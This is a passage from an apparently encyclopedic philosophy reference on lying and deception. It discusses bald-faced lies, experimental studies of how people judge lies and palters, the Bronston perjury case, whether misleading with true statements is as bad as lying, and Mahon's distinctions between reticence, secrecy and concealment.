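Lackey (2013) agrees that a liar may have no intention to deceive the listener, but thinks philosophers have been too quick to separate lying from deception altogether. On her definition, A lies to B if and only if A states that *p* to B, A believes that *p* is false, and A intends *to be deceptive* to B in stating that *p*. Being deceptive includes concealing information as well as trying to create a false belief. The student counts as a liar because he is withholding the admission that the dean needs to punish him. On Lackey's view, then, a liar must intend either to mislead or to conceal.

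The weak point in Lackey's argument is the claim that the student is concealing something. The dean already knows that the student cheated. He wants a confession because he could use it, though it would teach him nothing about the exam. By the definition of concealment used here, then, the student conceals nothing. The student could also have withheld his confession by saying "I won't answer that", which would not be deceptive, so the lie shares the feature Lackey relies on with a candid reply. Viebahn allows that the student may be acting deceptively in some sense, but not in the sense of trying to make the dean believe what he says.

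### What ordinary people say

Both sides claim to describe the everyday idea of lying, so researchers have asked people with no theory to defend. In an early study, Coleman and Kay had participants rate stories on a scale from 1 ("very sure non-lie") to 7 ("very sure lie"). A story with a false statement, a speaker who disbelieved it and an intention to deceive scored 6.96. A story that lacked only the intention to deceive scored 4.70, and one that lacked only the speaker's disbelief scored 3.48, which suggests that both features mattered to people but disbelief mattered more.

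Arico and Fallis (2013), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, found much stronger results with 216 philosophy undergraduates. They wrote six stories, each in four versions, so that every student rated an ordinary lie, a plain truth, a bald-faced lie, and a falsehood with a disclaimer such as "but I'm really bad with dates". More than 98% placed the bald-faced lie on the "lied" side of a seven-point scale, and nearly 94% gave it a 7. Its average rating was 6.88, compared with 6.89 for ordinary lies. The falsehoods with disclaimers averaged 6.34, which is a problem for Carson if a disclaimer cancels the speaker's guarantee.

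They also described a senator who makes a false claim about his opponent during a long day of television interviews. If he thought he was on the evening news but was really on a comedy show, his rating was 6.43. If he thought he was on the comedy show but was really on the news, it was 5.19. So people cared more about what he thought he was doing than about where he was, as Saul and Fallis would predict. (He scored 4.50 even when he was on the comedy show and knew it. Participants may simply expect politicians to lie.)

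These numbers would be strong evidence against the traditional definition if the participants thought the bald-faced liars had no intention to deceive. Arico and Fallis didn't ask participants whether they thought so, but considered it very unlikely that 98% had read an intention to deceive into stories where everyone knew the truth.

But later studies suggest that many people do think bald-faced liars intend to deceive. In *Understanding Bald-Faced Lies*, Meibauer (2016) gave participants eight cases, and overall they judged the speakers to be both lying and deceiving. In *No need for an intention to deceive?* (2017), Rutschmann and Wiegmann found that participants judged all the bald-faced lies to be lies, but widely credited the speakers with an intention to deceive. Perhaps they thought the student was deceiving someone other than the dean, or perhaps people just say "deceive" when somebody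 is behaving badly. Whatever the reason, the example of the student and the dean no longer seems a good test of whether ordinary people think a lie needs an intention to deceive.

The same experiments included what Rutschmann and Wiegmann call indifferent lies, where the speaker says something she believes is false but doesn't care whether the listener believes it. Participants judged that these were lies and that the speaker didn't intend to deceive. Krstić objected that such a speaker still deceives the listener intentionally. Wiegmann and Rutschmann (2020), in *Intending to deceive versus deceiving intentionally in indifferent lies*, accepted this but replied that deceiving intentionally is different from intending to deceive. A man who mows his lawn at six in the morning, knowing that it will wake his neighbour, arguably wakes him intentionally, but he doesn't mow the lawn in order to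 wake him.

This also affects how to read Meibauer's result. Krstić and Wiegmann (2024), in *Bald-Faced Lies, Blushing, and Noses that Grow*, point out that his German question is closer to "Did the speaker intentionally deceive?" than to his own translation, "Did the speaker act deceptively?" A yes doesn't show that participants thought the speaker aimed to deceive. Krstić and Wiegmann avoided the problem of common knowledge by using speakers who visibly give themselves away, for example by blushing. In two experiments, most participants judged that these speakers lied without intending to deceive.

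The best current evidence is that ordinary people count some statements as lies even without an intention to deceive, though perhaps not the ones that started the argument. People also condemn such lies. Arico and Fallis's students rated bald-faced lies about as wrong as ordinary ones, and Rutschmann and Wiegmann's participants thought lies were wrong whether or not the speaker intended to deceive. Sorensen thinks this is a mistake, because in his view lying is wrong due to the intent to deceive, which bald-faced lies lack. Park disagrees in *Assert What You Know*. She thinks that a bald-faced liar follows the conventions of assertion while breaking the rule that makes something an assertion, and that this is bad in itself.

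### False words that inform

A servant tells a visitor, "Madam is not at home." The servant knows she is upstairs. But visitors of the period understand the phrase to mean that it isn't convenient for her to see them, and that is what he wants this visitor to believe. On the traditional definition he hasn't lied, because he doesn't intend anyone to believe that she is out. He informs the visitor that she won't see him and openly withholds whether she is in the house, since the phrase is used in either case.

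This holds only if the servant believes that the visitor knows the convention. If the servant realizes that the visitor is a foreigner who will take the words literally, the same sentence becomes a lie. A polite remark can also be a lie. A husband who thinks his wife's new dress is ugly and too tight, but tells her that it looks good on her, is lying, even if kindly, because he wants her to believe what he says.

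A stranger kind of case involves a listener who distrusts the speaker. Suppose our used-car seller has an excellent car this time, and thinks there is only a 0.05 chance that the gearbox slips. The buyer starts at 0.5. She also thinks he is such a crook that he gives the opposite of the right answer nine times out of ten. If he tells her that the gearbox slips, her credence that it does will be

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1

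The gap between her credence and his falls from 0.45 to 0.05. If he had truthfully told her that the gearbox was sound, she would have gone to 0.9. So a seller who wants her to know the truth about the gearbox has to say something false.

Philosophers have called this an "altruistic lie", but on the traditional definition it isn't a lie, since the seller doesn't want her to believe his statement. On Fallis's first definition it probably is one, because he says what he believes is false in a conversation where he knows he shouldn't. By the intention standard, he informs her about the gearbox, which is an honest aim, but he is less honest about himself, because his method depends on her continuing to think that he is trying to cheat her, which he knows is untrue.

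Krstić designed a case to remove even that leftover deception. Tony has committed a murder in Artie's bar. Artie wants the police to catch him but is afraid to testify. He believes that he blushes always and only when he lies, and that the police know this. So he tells them that Tony has just rushed off to Polly's house, and adds, "Tony definitely did not commit the crime." He expects to blush at that moment, and he wants the police to realize that he is lying, why he is lying, and that Tony did it. Tony isn't there to be fooled. (In an earlier version he was hiding in the house and needed to hear the denial, so a critic could say that the speaker was deceiving *him* into thinking that the police had lost the trail.)

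Krstić rejects two possible replies: that Artie isn't really asserting that Tony is innocent, and that he is indirectly asserting that Tony is guilty. A blush isn't an agreed signal like a wink, and Artie expects the police to take him as asserting what he says. His plan also depends on their recognizing a lie, so it would be odd if he weren't telling one.

The case is a problem for Lackey too, because Artie isn't trying to conceal anything from the police. She could say that the statement itself is deceptive and only the blush reveals the truth. Krstić answers that Artie intends the statement and the blush to work together, so he doesn't intend to be deceptive, even if the statement would be deceptive on its own. The story is contrived and depends on Artie's odd belief about his own face, but a definition is supposed to cover contrived cases too. If Artie is lying, then someone can lie while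 intending only to inform the person he is talking to.

### The double bluff

A speaker can also try to deceive a distrustful listener by telling the truth. In a joke that was reputedly Sigmund Freud's favourite, Trofim meets Pavel on a train and asks where he is going. Pavel says Pinsk. Trofim knows this is true but still calls Pavel a liar, accusing him of saying Pinsk only so that Trofim would think he was going to Minsk.

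If Trofim has read him correctly, Pavel told the truth in the hope that Trofim wouldn't believe it. That isn't a lie on any of the rival definitions listed above, or on the traditional one, because Pavel believes what he said. But it is an attempt to mislead, and it would have been deception if it had worked. The car seller could do the same. If the gearbox really does slip, he can tell the buyer so, and she will conclude from his reputation that it is fine.

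Now suppose Pavel is going to Minsk and says "Pinsk" because he expects Trofim to suspect a double bluff and conclude that he is going to Pinsk. Mahon calls this a triple bluff. Pavel says something he believes is false and wants Trofim to believe it, so he lies on the traditional definition. Some philosophers who think a liar must also betray the listener's trust would disagree, because Trofim doesn't trust Pavel and Pavel isn't asking him to. Yet in both versions, Pavel aims to mislead Trofim about where he is going.

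| Case | Does the speaker believe his words? | Intention towards the listener, on the main point | Lie on the traditional definition? | Lie if the intention isn't required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student denies cheating | No | None of the three | No | Yes, if he is asserting it |
| "Madam is not at home" | Not literally | To inform | No | Probably not, since it is a euphemism |
| A falsehood told to a distrustful buyer | No | To inform | No | Probably |
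| Artie's blush | No | To inform | No | Yes, if he is asserting it |
| Double bluff | Yes | To mislead | No | No |

Lying and dishonesty therefore don't depend on the same intention. The traditional definition makes every lie an attempt to mislead, which implies that the student and Artie didn't lie, though most people would call them liars. If the definition is wrong about them, a lie depends on whether the speaker goes on record with something he believes is false, and he may do that with any intention towards the listener or with none. On either view, the double bluff shows that someone can try to mislead without lying.

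Someone who judges honesty by intentions can accept Artie more easily than the student. Artie lied to the police, but he was being about as honest with them as he dared. The student didn't try to change the dean's beliefs about the exam, but he asserted something he didn't believe, and most people would call that dishonest. A standard based on intentions won't count him as dishonest unless it also includes a rule against asserting what one disbelieves. The dean also has a practical reason to want such a rule. He wasn't misled about the exam, but he has learned that this student will put a falsehood on record when it benefits him, and next time the dean may not have the evidence to check.

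## Is a true statement that suggests something false dishonest?

A rule against asserting what one disbelieves would forbid the student's lie to the dean, but not a very common kind of deception. Suppose Mary had a date last night with her old boyfriend, Valentino. Her new boyfriend, John, asks, "Have you seen Valentino this week?" She replies that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, and she believes it, but it suggests that she hasn't seen him.

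The linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay wrote this story for their 1981 experiment on the English word *lie*, and later researchers have often reused it. Mary says nothing false, but John will almost certainly conclude that she hasn't seen Valentino.

### How the answer misleads

On Grice's account of implicature, John's reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. I asked a yes-or-no question, and Mary told me about Valentino's health.
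2. I assume she is trying to answer me, so his health must bear on my question.
3. Someone who has had mononucleosis for two weeks is probably at home in bed, and the illness is catching. That would be a good reason for her not to have seen him.
4. If she had seen him, "yes" would have been shorter and would have told me what I wanted to know.
5. She knows I can work this out, and she has said nothing to stop me.
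6. So she means that she hasn't seen him.
7. She would know, so she hasn't.

John's only mistake is the assumption in step 2. Mary could have cancelled the implicature by adding "but I saw him last night".

Suppose John starts with a credence of 0.3 that Mary has seen Valentino. Mary knows that she has, so her own credence is 1, but she hopes to lower his to perhaps 0.05. She would have had the same aim if she had said "no". Her reply therefore belongs with lying on the intention test, even though she has done nothing wrong on the literal-truth test.

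The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes Mary's reply as a palter, an attempt to mislead with a true statement, and says that it isn't a lie on the traditional definition because she believes her own words. Others disagree. Sissela Bok defined a lie as any intentionally deceptive message that someone states, which covers Mary's reply. The linguist Jörg Meibauer keeps more of the traditional definition, but on his view a speaker who asserts something lies if she believes it is false or uses it to implicate something else that she believes is false.

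### Do people call it a lie?

Mary's story was one of eight in the Coleman and Kay study described earlier, which analysed answers from 67 native speakers of American English. Of the three features they varied, her answer has only the intention to deceive. Their ranking of these features, as quoted on the blog hellog (2016), puts that intention second, behind the speaker's disbelief and ahead of actual falsity.

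One respondent commented that Mary could keep the date to herself because she and John weren't engaged, while others thought the relationship was serious enough to make her answer a lie. These respondents seem to have been deciding what Mary owed John as much as what the word "lie" means.

The meaning of "lie" also varies between languages. Adha (2020), in *Indonesians do not believe in lying*, gave translated stories to Indonesian speakers and analysed 102 responses. On a scale where 7 is a definite lie and 4 means "can't say", Mary's answer averaged 3.22. A nurse who misremembered a patient's chart and gave a doctor the wrong information scored 4.59. The respondents therefore rated an honest mistake as more of a lie than a deliberate deception. Some explained that the nurse had pretended to know. In a later dissertation, Adha reviews studies of Japanese speakers and of Tzeltal speakers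 in Mexico, who also cared most about whether the statement was false.

In English, two experiments on almost the same reply gave opposite results. For *Are false implicatures lies?*, Weissman and Terkourafi (2018) wrote 15 short dialogues, each in three versions. In one version the speaker's words and what they suggested were both true, in another both were false, and in the third the words were true but suggested something false. Sixty Americans each rated one version of every dialogue from 1 ("definitely not a lie") to 7 ("definitely a lie"). Excluding one dialogue that relied on irony, the fully true versions averaged 1.41, the fully false ones 6.18, and the true but misleading ones 3.01. Mary's answer scored 2.8.

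Only two of the misleading dialogues scored clearly above the midpoint. In one, a woman who has eaten all six of her flatmate's cupcakes admits, "I ate three." She did eat three, but participants rated her statement 6.5. Weissman and Terkourafi suspect that this isn't an implicature, because "three" in that sentence may mean exactly three.

The participants might have said that Mary didn't lie because they didn't think she was trying to deceive anyone. To check this, Weissman and Terkourafi showed 40 other people the situations without the dialogue and asked how likely each speaker was to try to lie. Mary scored 3.65 out of 4. Across all the stories, these expectations had no significant correlation with the lie ratings. The ratings were better predicted by an earlier study, in which people judged similar sentences from the point of view of someone who takes everything literally. It seems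 that people can expect Mary to try to lie and still say that she didn't.

In *How the truth can make a great lie*, Wiegmann and Willemsen (2017) told people in Britain a story about Jane, who works with her ex-fiancé, Steven, and had coffee with him today to finish a project. Her jealous partner, Peter, asks if she saw him. She replies, "Steven has been sick the whole week," which is true, although he came to work anyway. Of 104 participants, 84 (81%) agreed that she had lied. In another story, a buyer asks whether the milometer on a used car is accurate. The salesman knows that someone has turned it back by 30,000 miles, but truthfully says that it measures distance to within 0.1%. Here, 78% said he had lied.

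The way the researchers asked is probably part of the explanation. Wiegmann and Willemsen's participants could only agree or disagree that Jane lied, so some may have agreed because they disapproved of her and had no other way to say so. Wiegmann and Willemsen raised this objection and varied the number of questions in a later experiment to address it, and they still concluded that people count misleading implicatures as lies. The stories also differed. Participants read that Jane answered as she did to avoid confirming the meeting, and that Peter was deceived as she intended, while Weissman and Terkourafi left their readers to work out Mary's aim.

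Meibauer (2023), in *On commitment to untruthful implicatures*, thinks the evidence increasingly favours his view and that people care about how far the speaker is committed to what she implies. This would help to explain the cupcakes, since someone who answers an accusation with "I ate three" is presenting three as the total. But even if most English speakers don't call Mary a liar, she may still be dishonest. People who deny that she lied can consistently say that she deceived John on purpose.

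### Does the listener share the blame?

Many people feel that Mary has behaved a little better than she would have by saying "no". In 1997 the philosopher Jonathan Adler suggested that this is because a liar takes full responsibility for a false claim by asserting it, whereas a listener who draws a false conclusion from a true statement is partly responsible for the mistake. John could have noticed that Mary hadn't answered his question and asked again.

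American perjury law puts the burden on the questioner for much the same reason. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the film producer Samuel Bronston was testifying about his company's bankruptcy. A creditor's lawyer asked if he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked if he ever had. Bronston replied that the company had an account in Zurich for about six months. That was true, but Bronston had also once held a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years. A jury convicted him of perjury, and the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction.

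Like Mary's answer, Bronston's is about something slightly different from the question and is relevant only if the real answer is no. Chief Justice Burger accepted that Bronston might have deliberately chosen it to evade the question. But the perjury statute applies to a witness who states something he doesn't believe, not to one who only implies it. Burger thought that in casual conversation a listener might reasonably infer that Bronston had never had a personal account. A cross-examining lawyer, though, is supposed to notice when an answer doesn't fit the question, and can ask again until it does.

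The Court also worried about innocent witnesses. People often wander off the point under the pressure of questioning, and a jury would have to guess who had done so deliberately. The Court preferred that lawyers solve the problem by asking better questions.

The Supreme Court didn't treat every technically true answer this way. The trial judge had imagined a witness who says he entered a shop five times when he knows he entered it fifty times. The Court doubted that this answer was even technically true, because the truth of an answer depends on the question it answers. Weissman and Terkourafi's participants seem to have judged the cupcake example the same way.

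The rule depends on a trained questioner who expects evasion, and even then it can fail. In January 1998 the journalist Jim Lehrer asked President Bill Clinton about Monica Lewinsky, and Clinton said that there "is not a sexual relationship". Lehrer then asked in the past tense whether there had been one. Clinton, whose relationship with Lewinsky had ended months before, again answered in the present tense.

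John is in a worse position than either questioner. He can't cross-examine his girlfriend without showing that he distrusts her, which may do more damage than the answer is worth. He also wasn't careless, since any competent speaker of English would have made the same inference, and Mary chose her words because she knew he would make it.

Jennifer Saul has a more basic objection to the argument. She argues that a wrongdoer is no less guilty when the victim is partly responsible for what happens to him. Someone who walks down a dangerous alley at night may have been foolish, but the mugger who attacks him has done just as much wrong as one who attacks a careful person. Saul seems right, so even if John is partly responsible, that doesn't reduce Mary's responsibility.

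### Credibility and trust

Another defence of the distinction relies on Carson's view that a statement comes with a guarantee of its truth. Adler and Alan Strudler both think there is something distinctive about breaking this guarantee. The liar asks the listener to take his word for something he disbelieves, while Mary gives her word only about Valentino's health, and she is reliable about that.

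Saul replies with cases in which misleading someone with a true statement seems morally no better than lying. George wants to kill Frieda, who has a deadly peanut allergy, and cooks her dinner in peanut oil. She asks if he put any peanuts in it. He dislikes lying, so he says truthfully that he didn't put any peanuts in. In a gentler case, a dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him yesterday, when he was happy and healthy, but has since learned that he died. Saul doubts that saying "I saw him yesterday and he was happy and healthy" is any better than saying "He's fine." She allows exceptions for settings such as courtrooms and grants that choosing to mislead may reveal something about a person's character.

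The peanut case is less conclusive than it looks because George is attempting murder, and a small moral difference between two ways of doing that would be very hard to notice. The case of the dying woman is a better test because the doctor does little else wrong, and there the two replies do seem about equally good or bad.

Jonathan Webber replied to Saul in 2013 that lying damages a speaker's credibility more than misleading does. If John finds out about the date, he will stop trusting what Mary implies, but he can still trust what she says outright. He can ask, "Did you see him, yes or no?" and believe the answer. If she had lied, he couldn't trust either. Since people need to get information from each other, they have good reason to condemn lying more severely than misleading.

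The argument works only if listeners keep trusting a palterer's direct statements. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, came close to testing this with 80 students, each of whom played the owner of land worth much more to a commercial developer than to a residential one. The buyer, who was working for the researchers, planned a commercial development. When the student asked about it, the buyer told the truth, lied, or paltered by saying, "We have only ever developed residential property before."

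| Buyer's answer | Sellers who then believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price they would accept | Buyer's honesty, once they knew the plan (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.64 million | 5.99 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.46 million | 2.98 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.23 million | 2.32 |

The palter fooled the sellers about as well as the lie did. Once they knew the truth, they rated the palterer slightly more honest than the liar, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Their trust fell by 1.85 points after a palter and 2.24 after a lie.

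This suggests that paltering may not protect a person's reputation, but it doesn't refute Webber. The researchers asked how much the sellers trusted the buyer in general, not whether they would believe the buyer's plain yes or no. The study also had so few students that it could have missed a modest difference. Webber may be right that John *could* go on trusting Mary's direct answers, even if most people in his position would be too annoyed to do so.

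### How palterers see themselves

People who palter (mislead with true statements) tend to judge it more kindly than the people they mislead do. Rogers and colleagues surveyed 184 executives on a negotiation course. About half (52%) said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, while only 21% said they lied outright that often. 32% thought they were being honest when they paltered, compared with 5% when they lied. Yet 88% said they paltered to get a better deal, so few could have thought the misleading impression was an accident.

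People will even give up money to avoid lying. In an online experiment, 550 participants imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start, and a buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. Half could tell the truth or lie, and the rest could tell the truth or palter by describing how well the car had started in freezing weather the week before. Lying gave them an 80% chance of a one-dollar bonus, paltering 60%, and telling the truth 30%. Even so, 71% of those who could palter did, compared with 55% of those who could lie. Participants also rated paltering as much more ethical than lying, at 4.05 out of 7 against 2.12.

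Another experiment paired real buyers and sellers online and told some of the buyers to palter about their plans for the land. Those buyers rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers, after learning what the buyers had known, rated it at 2.8. Some of that gap has nothing to do with paltering, because buyers told to be honest rated themselves at 6.1 and got only 4.6 from the sellers, although a fifth of these buyers paltered anyway. The gap was wider for buyers told to palter, but the difference was only marginally significant.

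Palterers who made a deal earned 16% more, but 15% of the paltering pairs failed to agree, compared with 2% of the others, and this cancelled out the extra profit.

The literal-truth test closely matches the view of the palterer, who remembers that every word was true, and the intention test closely matches that of the target, who remembers being misled. The target has the better case, since the palterer chose those words for what the target would conclude from them.

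### False beliefs the speaker foresees

The speakers so far have wanted their listeners to believe something false, but a speaker can also expect a listener to form a false belief without wanting it. Suppose John has been sharing a water bottle with Valentino at football practice. When he mentions Valentino, Mary's first thought is that John may have caught mononucleosis, so she tells him about the illness. As she speaks, she realizes that he will take her answer as a "no".

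We can tell the two Marys apart by asking what would make each one's plan fail. If John replies, "So you did see him?", the first Mary's plan has failed, but the second Mary's has worked because he now knows about the illness. The second Mary foresaw his false belief, but her plan didn't depend on it, so by the definitions used here she didn't intend to mislead him.

She could still correct him in a few words, however. If she notices the mistake and says nothing for the rest of the evening, she may have decided that she likes him not knowing. In that case she now intends to leave him with a false belief, and that is misleading. Or she may simply not care enough to correct him. Under the intention test, her silence in the second case is not dishonest, which seems too lenient when correcting him would be so easy. A defender of the test could say that she is careless with John's beliefs and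 that carelessness is a different fault. That is reasonable, but it means that people need a standard of care as well as a rule about intentions.

The standard can't be very demanding, because people telling a story can't stop to correct every small false inference. One of Weissman and Terkourafi's speakers says, "I won the lottery and bought a house," when he bought the house first. Everyone in a preliminary test assumed the lottery win came first, yet the remark scored only 1.9 as a lie. He might want people to think that the lottery paid for the house, or he might just be listing two pieces of good news.

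### Denials and different listeners

When John finds out about the date, Mary can say, "I never said I hadn't seen him." This is true, but John can still accuse her of meaning him to think so. She can deny that too, and claim that she was only making conversation about Valentino's health. If she had lied with a plain "no", she would have had no such excuse.

The intention test concerns what Mary was trying to do, not whether she can convincingly deny it. But John has to infer her intention, and his best evidence is his own question. She could have answered it in one word, but she chose a reply that would be pointless unless the answer was no. If she had mentioned the illness unprompted, her denial would be much easier to believe.

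People judge a misleading true statement more harshly when it follows a direct question. Rogers and colleagues had 255 participants imagine that they had misled a buyer about a car's engine. Those whose buyer had asked about the engine rated their own ethics at 2.74 out of 7, compared with 3.41 for those whose buyer had asked only about dents.

An implicature also depends on who is listening. Suppose a trusting John thinks there is a 2% chance that Mary would give this reply if she had seen Valentino, and a 30% chance that she would give it if she hadn't. Starting from 0.3, his credence that she saw him becomes

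(0.3 × 0.02) / (0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.03

A suspicious John thinks that she would dodge the question half the time if she had seen him, and would answer this way only 20% of the time if she hadn't. His credence becomes

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.52

Mary's true sentence would mislead a trusting John but tip off a suspicious one. If she believes he is trusting in both cases, her intention is the same, so by the intention test she is equally dishonest whether or not she succeeds in misleading him.

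With a large audience, a speaker may know that some people will get the wrong idea whatever she says. Suppose a health official can word a true warning in two ways. One will leave 100 out of 1,000 readers too frightened, and the other will leave 300 too relaxed. If she picks the first because it misleads fewer people, she expects 100 readers to form false beliefs but doesn't intend any of them to. If she instead picked a wording that only specialists would understand, because she wanted everyone else to misread it, she would be informing the specialists and deliberately misleading the public.

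### Leaving out a truth that would mislead

Sometimes the plain truth would give the listener a false belief. Suppose Mary had no date with Valentino and only met him for a minute in the queue at the pharmacy. John is jealous, and if she says "yes" when he asks whether she has seen Valentino, he will think they are getting back together. So she tells him instead that Valentino has mononucleosis.

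There are two claims to keep track of, and the numbers here are invented.

| Mary's reply | John's credence that she saw Valentino (hers is 1) | John's credence that they are getting back together (hers is 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Before she answers | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| "Yes." | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "He's been sick for two weeks." | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| "Yes, for a minute at the pharmacy. He looked awful." | 1.00 | 0.05 |

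Her reply about the illness misleads him about the meeting but informs him about the relationship, which he probably cares about more. That makes it kinder than the original Mary's answer, and arguably less dishonest. But the longer reply would bring him closer to the truth about both. If she thinks he would believe the longer reply, wanting to prevent a misunderstanding doesn't explain why she chose the one about the illness.

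Wiegmann and Willemsen's Jane could have offered a similar excuse. When Steven raised getting back together, she told him that they needed to concentrate on the project, and a bare "yes" might have made Peter imagine something worse. Most participants still said that she lied. But they had also read that she sometimes thought about going back to Steven, which gave them reason to doubt that she was protecting Peter from a mistake.

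The case is hardest if John won't believe the pharmacy story. Any answer Mary gives will then leave him wrong about something, and refusing to answer would probably alarm him as much as a "yes". Even if she picks the answer that leaves him least wrong about what matters to him, she is still intentionally giving him a false belief about the meeting. Her choice would have been easier if he hadn't asked, because she could have not mentioned the pharmacy without suggesting that she hadn't seen Valentino.

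## When is concealing information honest?

If John never asks about Valentino, most people would see nothing dishonest in Mary not mentioning that she met Valentino at the pharmacy. But some philosophers count keeping a person ignorant as a way of deceiving him. On their view, Mary deceives John a little by staying silent, even if he never forms a false belief.

### Eight ways to deceive

The best-known version of this view comes from the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, who in 1977 sorted deception by its effect on the listener's beliefs. The listener can gain a false belief, keep a false belief, lose a true belief, or never gain a true one. The deceiver can cause or allow each of these, which makes eight kinds of deception. Most of the examples below come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

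| What happens to the listener | The deceiver causes it | The deceiver allows it |
|---|---|---|
| He gains a false belief | Tells him a lie, which he believes | Lets him believe a news story that the head of their company resigned for health reasons, knowing that the board threw her out for mismanaging funds |
| He keeps a false belief | Talks him out of a doubt that would have led him to the truth | Doesn't correct a child who believes in Santa Claus |
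| He loses a true belief | Distracts a forgetful man so that he loses a memory for good | Doesn't stop somebody else from distracting him |
| He never gains a true belief | Hides the newspaper page that reports a distant earthquake | Doesn't mention the earthquake |

Chisholm and Feehan called the first two rows positive deception and the last two negative deception. They were less sure about the bottom row, which they called deception only *secundum quid* (in a qualified way). They ranked failing to mention something as the least bad of the eight. They also noted that Augustine and Thomas Aquinas had discussed the same behaviour without calling it deception. Aquinas thought it lawful to withhold the truth prudently.

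The philosopher James Edwin Mahon sides with Augustine and Aquinas. Having no idea what the capital of Estonia is differs from mistakenly thinking it is Riga. In the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, a company erases its clients' memories of former lovers. This leaves the clients ignorant of part of their past, but Mahon doesn't think the company deceives them.

One could reply that silence and denial differ only in degree. If the car seller says nothing, the buyer's credence that the gearbox slips stays at 0.3, far below his 0.95. If she believes his denial, it falls to 0.05. On this measure she is badly off either way, because silence alone leaves a gap of 0.65 between their credences and the denial adds only 0.25.

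But the two buyers will behave differently. Suppose that a mechanic charges $100 to check a gearbox and that replacing a bad one costs $1,000. The buyer whose seller stayed silent puts the chance of a bad gearbox at 0.3, so she expects to lose $300 on average if she skips the check, and she pays for it. The buyer who was lied to puts the chance at 0.05, so she expects to lose $50 and skips the check. The lie has talked her out of protecting herself, which silence would not have done. This is a good reason to keep Mahon's distinction, but it covers only listeners who know that they are ignorant. A buyer who has never heard that this model's gearbox can fail won't think to have it checked, even if the seller says nothing.

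### A false belief left alone

Mahon's objection doesn't apply to a child who believes in Santa Claus, because the child is mistaken, not just ignorant. It is hard to say whether an adult who doesn't correct the belief has deceived the child.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a deceiver causes someone to *keep* a false belief only if the person would have given it up, or been more likely to, had the deceiver not acted. Mahon adds that the deceiver must bring about evidence on which the person relies. Parents who leave a half-eaten carrot by the fireplace as a sign of Santa's reindeer meet both conditions, but a neighbour who changes the subject when the child talks about Santa probably meets neither.

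The used-car buyer who arrives convinced that the gearbox is sound, at 0.02, is a less innocent case. The seller could keep her convinced in several ways:

- She asks to drive up a steep hill, where the gearbox would slip, and he takes her along a flat road instead. He has arranged misleading evidence, so if she stays convinced because of it, he has deceived her.
- She says, "At least the gearbox is sound," and he smiles. The smile is evidence too, since she will take it for agreement. Fallis (2018), in *Lying and omissions*, goes further and argues that even not speaking can be a lie where people can take it as a communication.
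- She says nothing about the gearbox, and neither does he. He has given her no evidence, so on Mahon's definition he hasn't deceived her.

The third seller may still intend to mislead her, because intending to mislead, as defined here, includes aiming to leave someone with a belief one thinks is false. His intention can be as bad as the first seller's even though he has done nothing to carry it out. We could tell whether he has this intention by how he would react if a friend of hers who knows the car walked up while they were talking. A seller who only preferred not to raise the subject would let the friend speak, perhaps with some embarrassment, but one who wanted her to keep her false belief would try to get the friend out of earshot.

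By the same test, the neighbour intends to mislead the child if he hopes the child will believe in Santa for one more Christmas and would shush an older cousin about to reveal the truth. It would be odd to call him a dishonest man for it, but he can't say he was merely minding his own business.

### From candour to secrecy

In *Secrets vs. Lies*, Mahon ranks seven acts by how much of their beliefs speakers share, from most to least: candour, non-acknowledgment, informativeness, reticence, secrecy, deception and lying. He defines the first five using Grice's maxims of quantity, under which a speaker should give as much information as an exchange needs, and no more.

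| Act | Does the speaker think the listener already believes it? | Does the speaker think the exchange needs it? | Does the speaker say it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candour | No | No | Yes |
| Non-acknowledgment | Yes, and both know that they both do | Yes | No |
| Informativeness | Either | Yes | Yes |
| Reticence | No | No | No |
| Keeping a secret | No | Yes | No |

A customer is candid if he tells the bookshop assistant that he is buying a novel because one of its characters is based on his friend. Non-acknowledgment means not mentioning something that everyone involved already knows. Mahon takes his example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who imagines two writers meeting at a cocktail party after one has published a harsh review of the other's book. They talk a bit stiffly about real estate, but neither is keeping information from the other, because both know about the review. Mahon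 also counts bald-faced lies as non-acknowledgment, so on his view, the student who denies cheating is refusing to acknowledge something that he and the dean both know.

Whether withholding information is reticence or secrecy depends on the conversation rather than the information. If a man with an inoperable tumour doesn't mention it to a stranger on a plane, he is being reticent, because they are only passing the time and the stranger wouldn't expect him to bring it up. If he doesn't mention it to his son, he may be keeping a secret. Nagel thought reticence isn't dishonest because everybody knows the conventions behind it. People don't assume they are hearing everything a stranger thinks, so they don't draw false conclusions from what he leaves out.

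Mahon arrives at his definition of a secret by criticizing earlier ones. Sissela Bok wrote that to keep a secret from someone is to prevent him from learning it. Mahon objects that I can keep a secret from you even if you already know it. If I hide two friends' divorce from you, and you turn out to have known all along, you can still accuse me of keeping it secret. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele defined a secret as information that someone intentionally withholds, and insisted that information must be true. But a person can keep secret what he believes is a friend's affair, and later find out that there wasn't one. Like lying, keeping a secret depends on what a person believes and is trying to do, whether or not the belief is true or the attempt succeeds.

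Scheppele's definition also counts all reticence as keeping a secret. Adding that the listener must *want* the information doesn't fix this, because the stranger on the plane may badly want to know the man's salary. Mahon therefore requires that the speaker consider the information relevant, but this gives a self-serving speaker an easy excuse. A car seller who has persuaded himself that the gearbox is irrelevant, because the buyer asked only about fuel consumption, is merely being reticent on this definition, not keeping a secret.

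Mahon, like some other philosophers, uses "conceal" only for deceptive hiding, so in his vocabulary no concealment would be honest. This reference uses the word more broadly, to cover most of what he calls secrecy and some of what he calls reticence.

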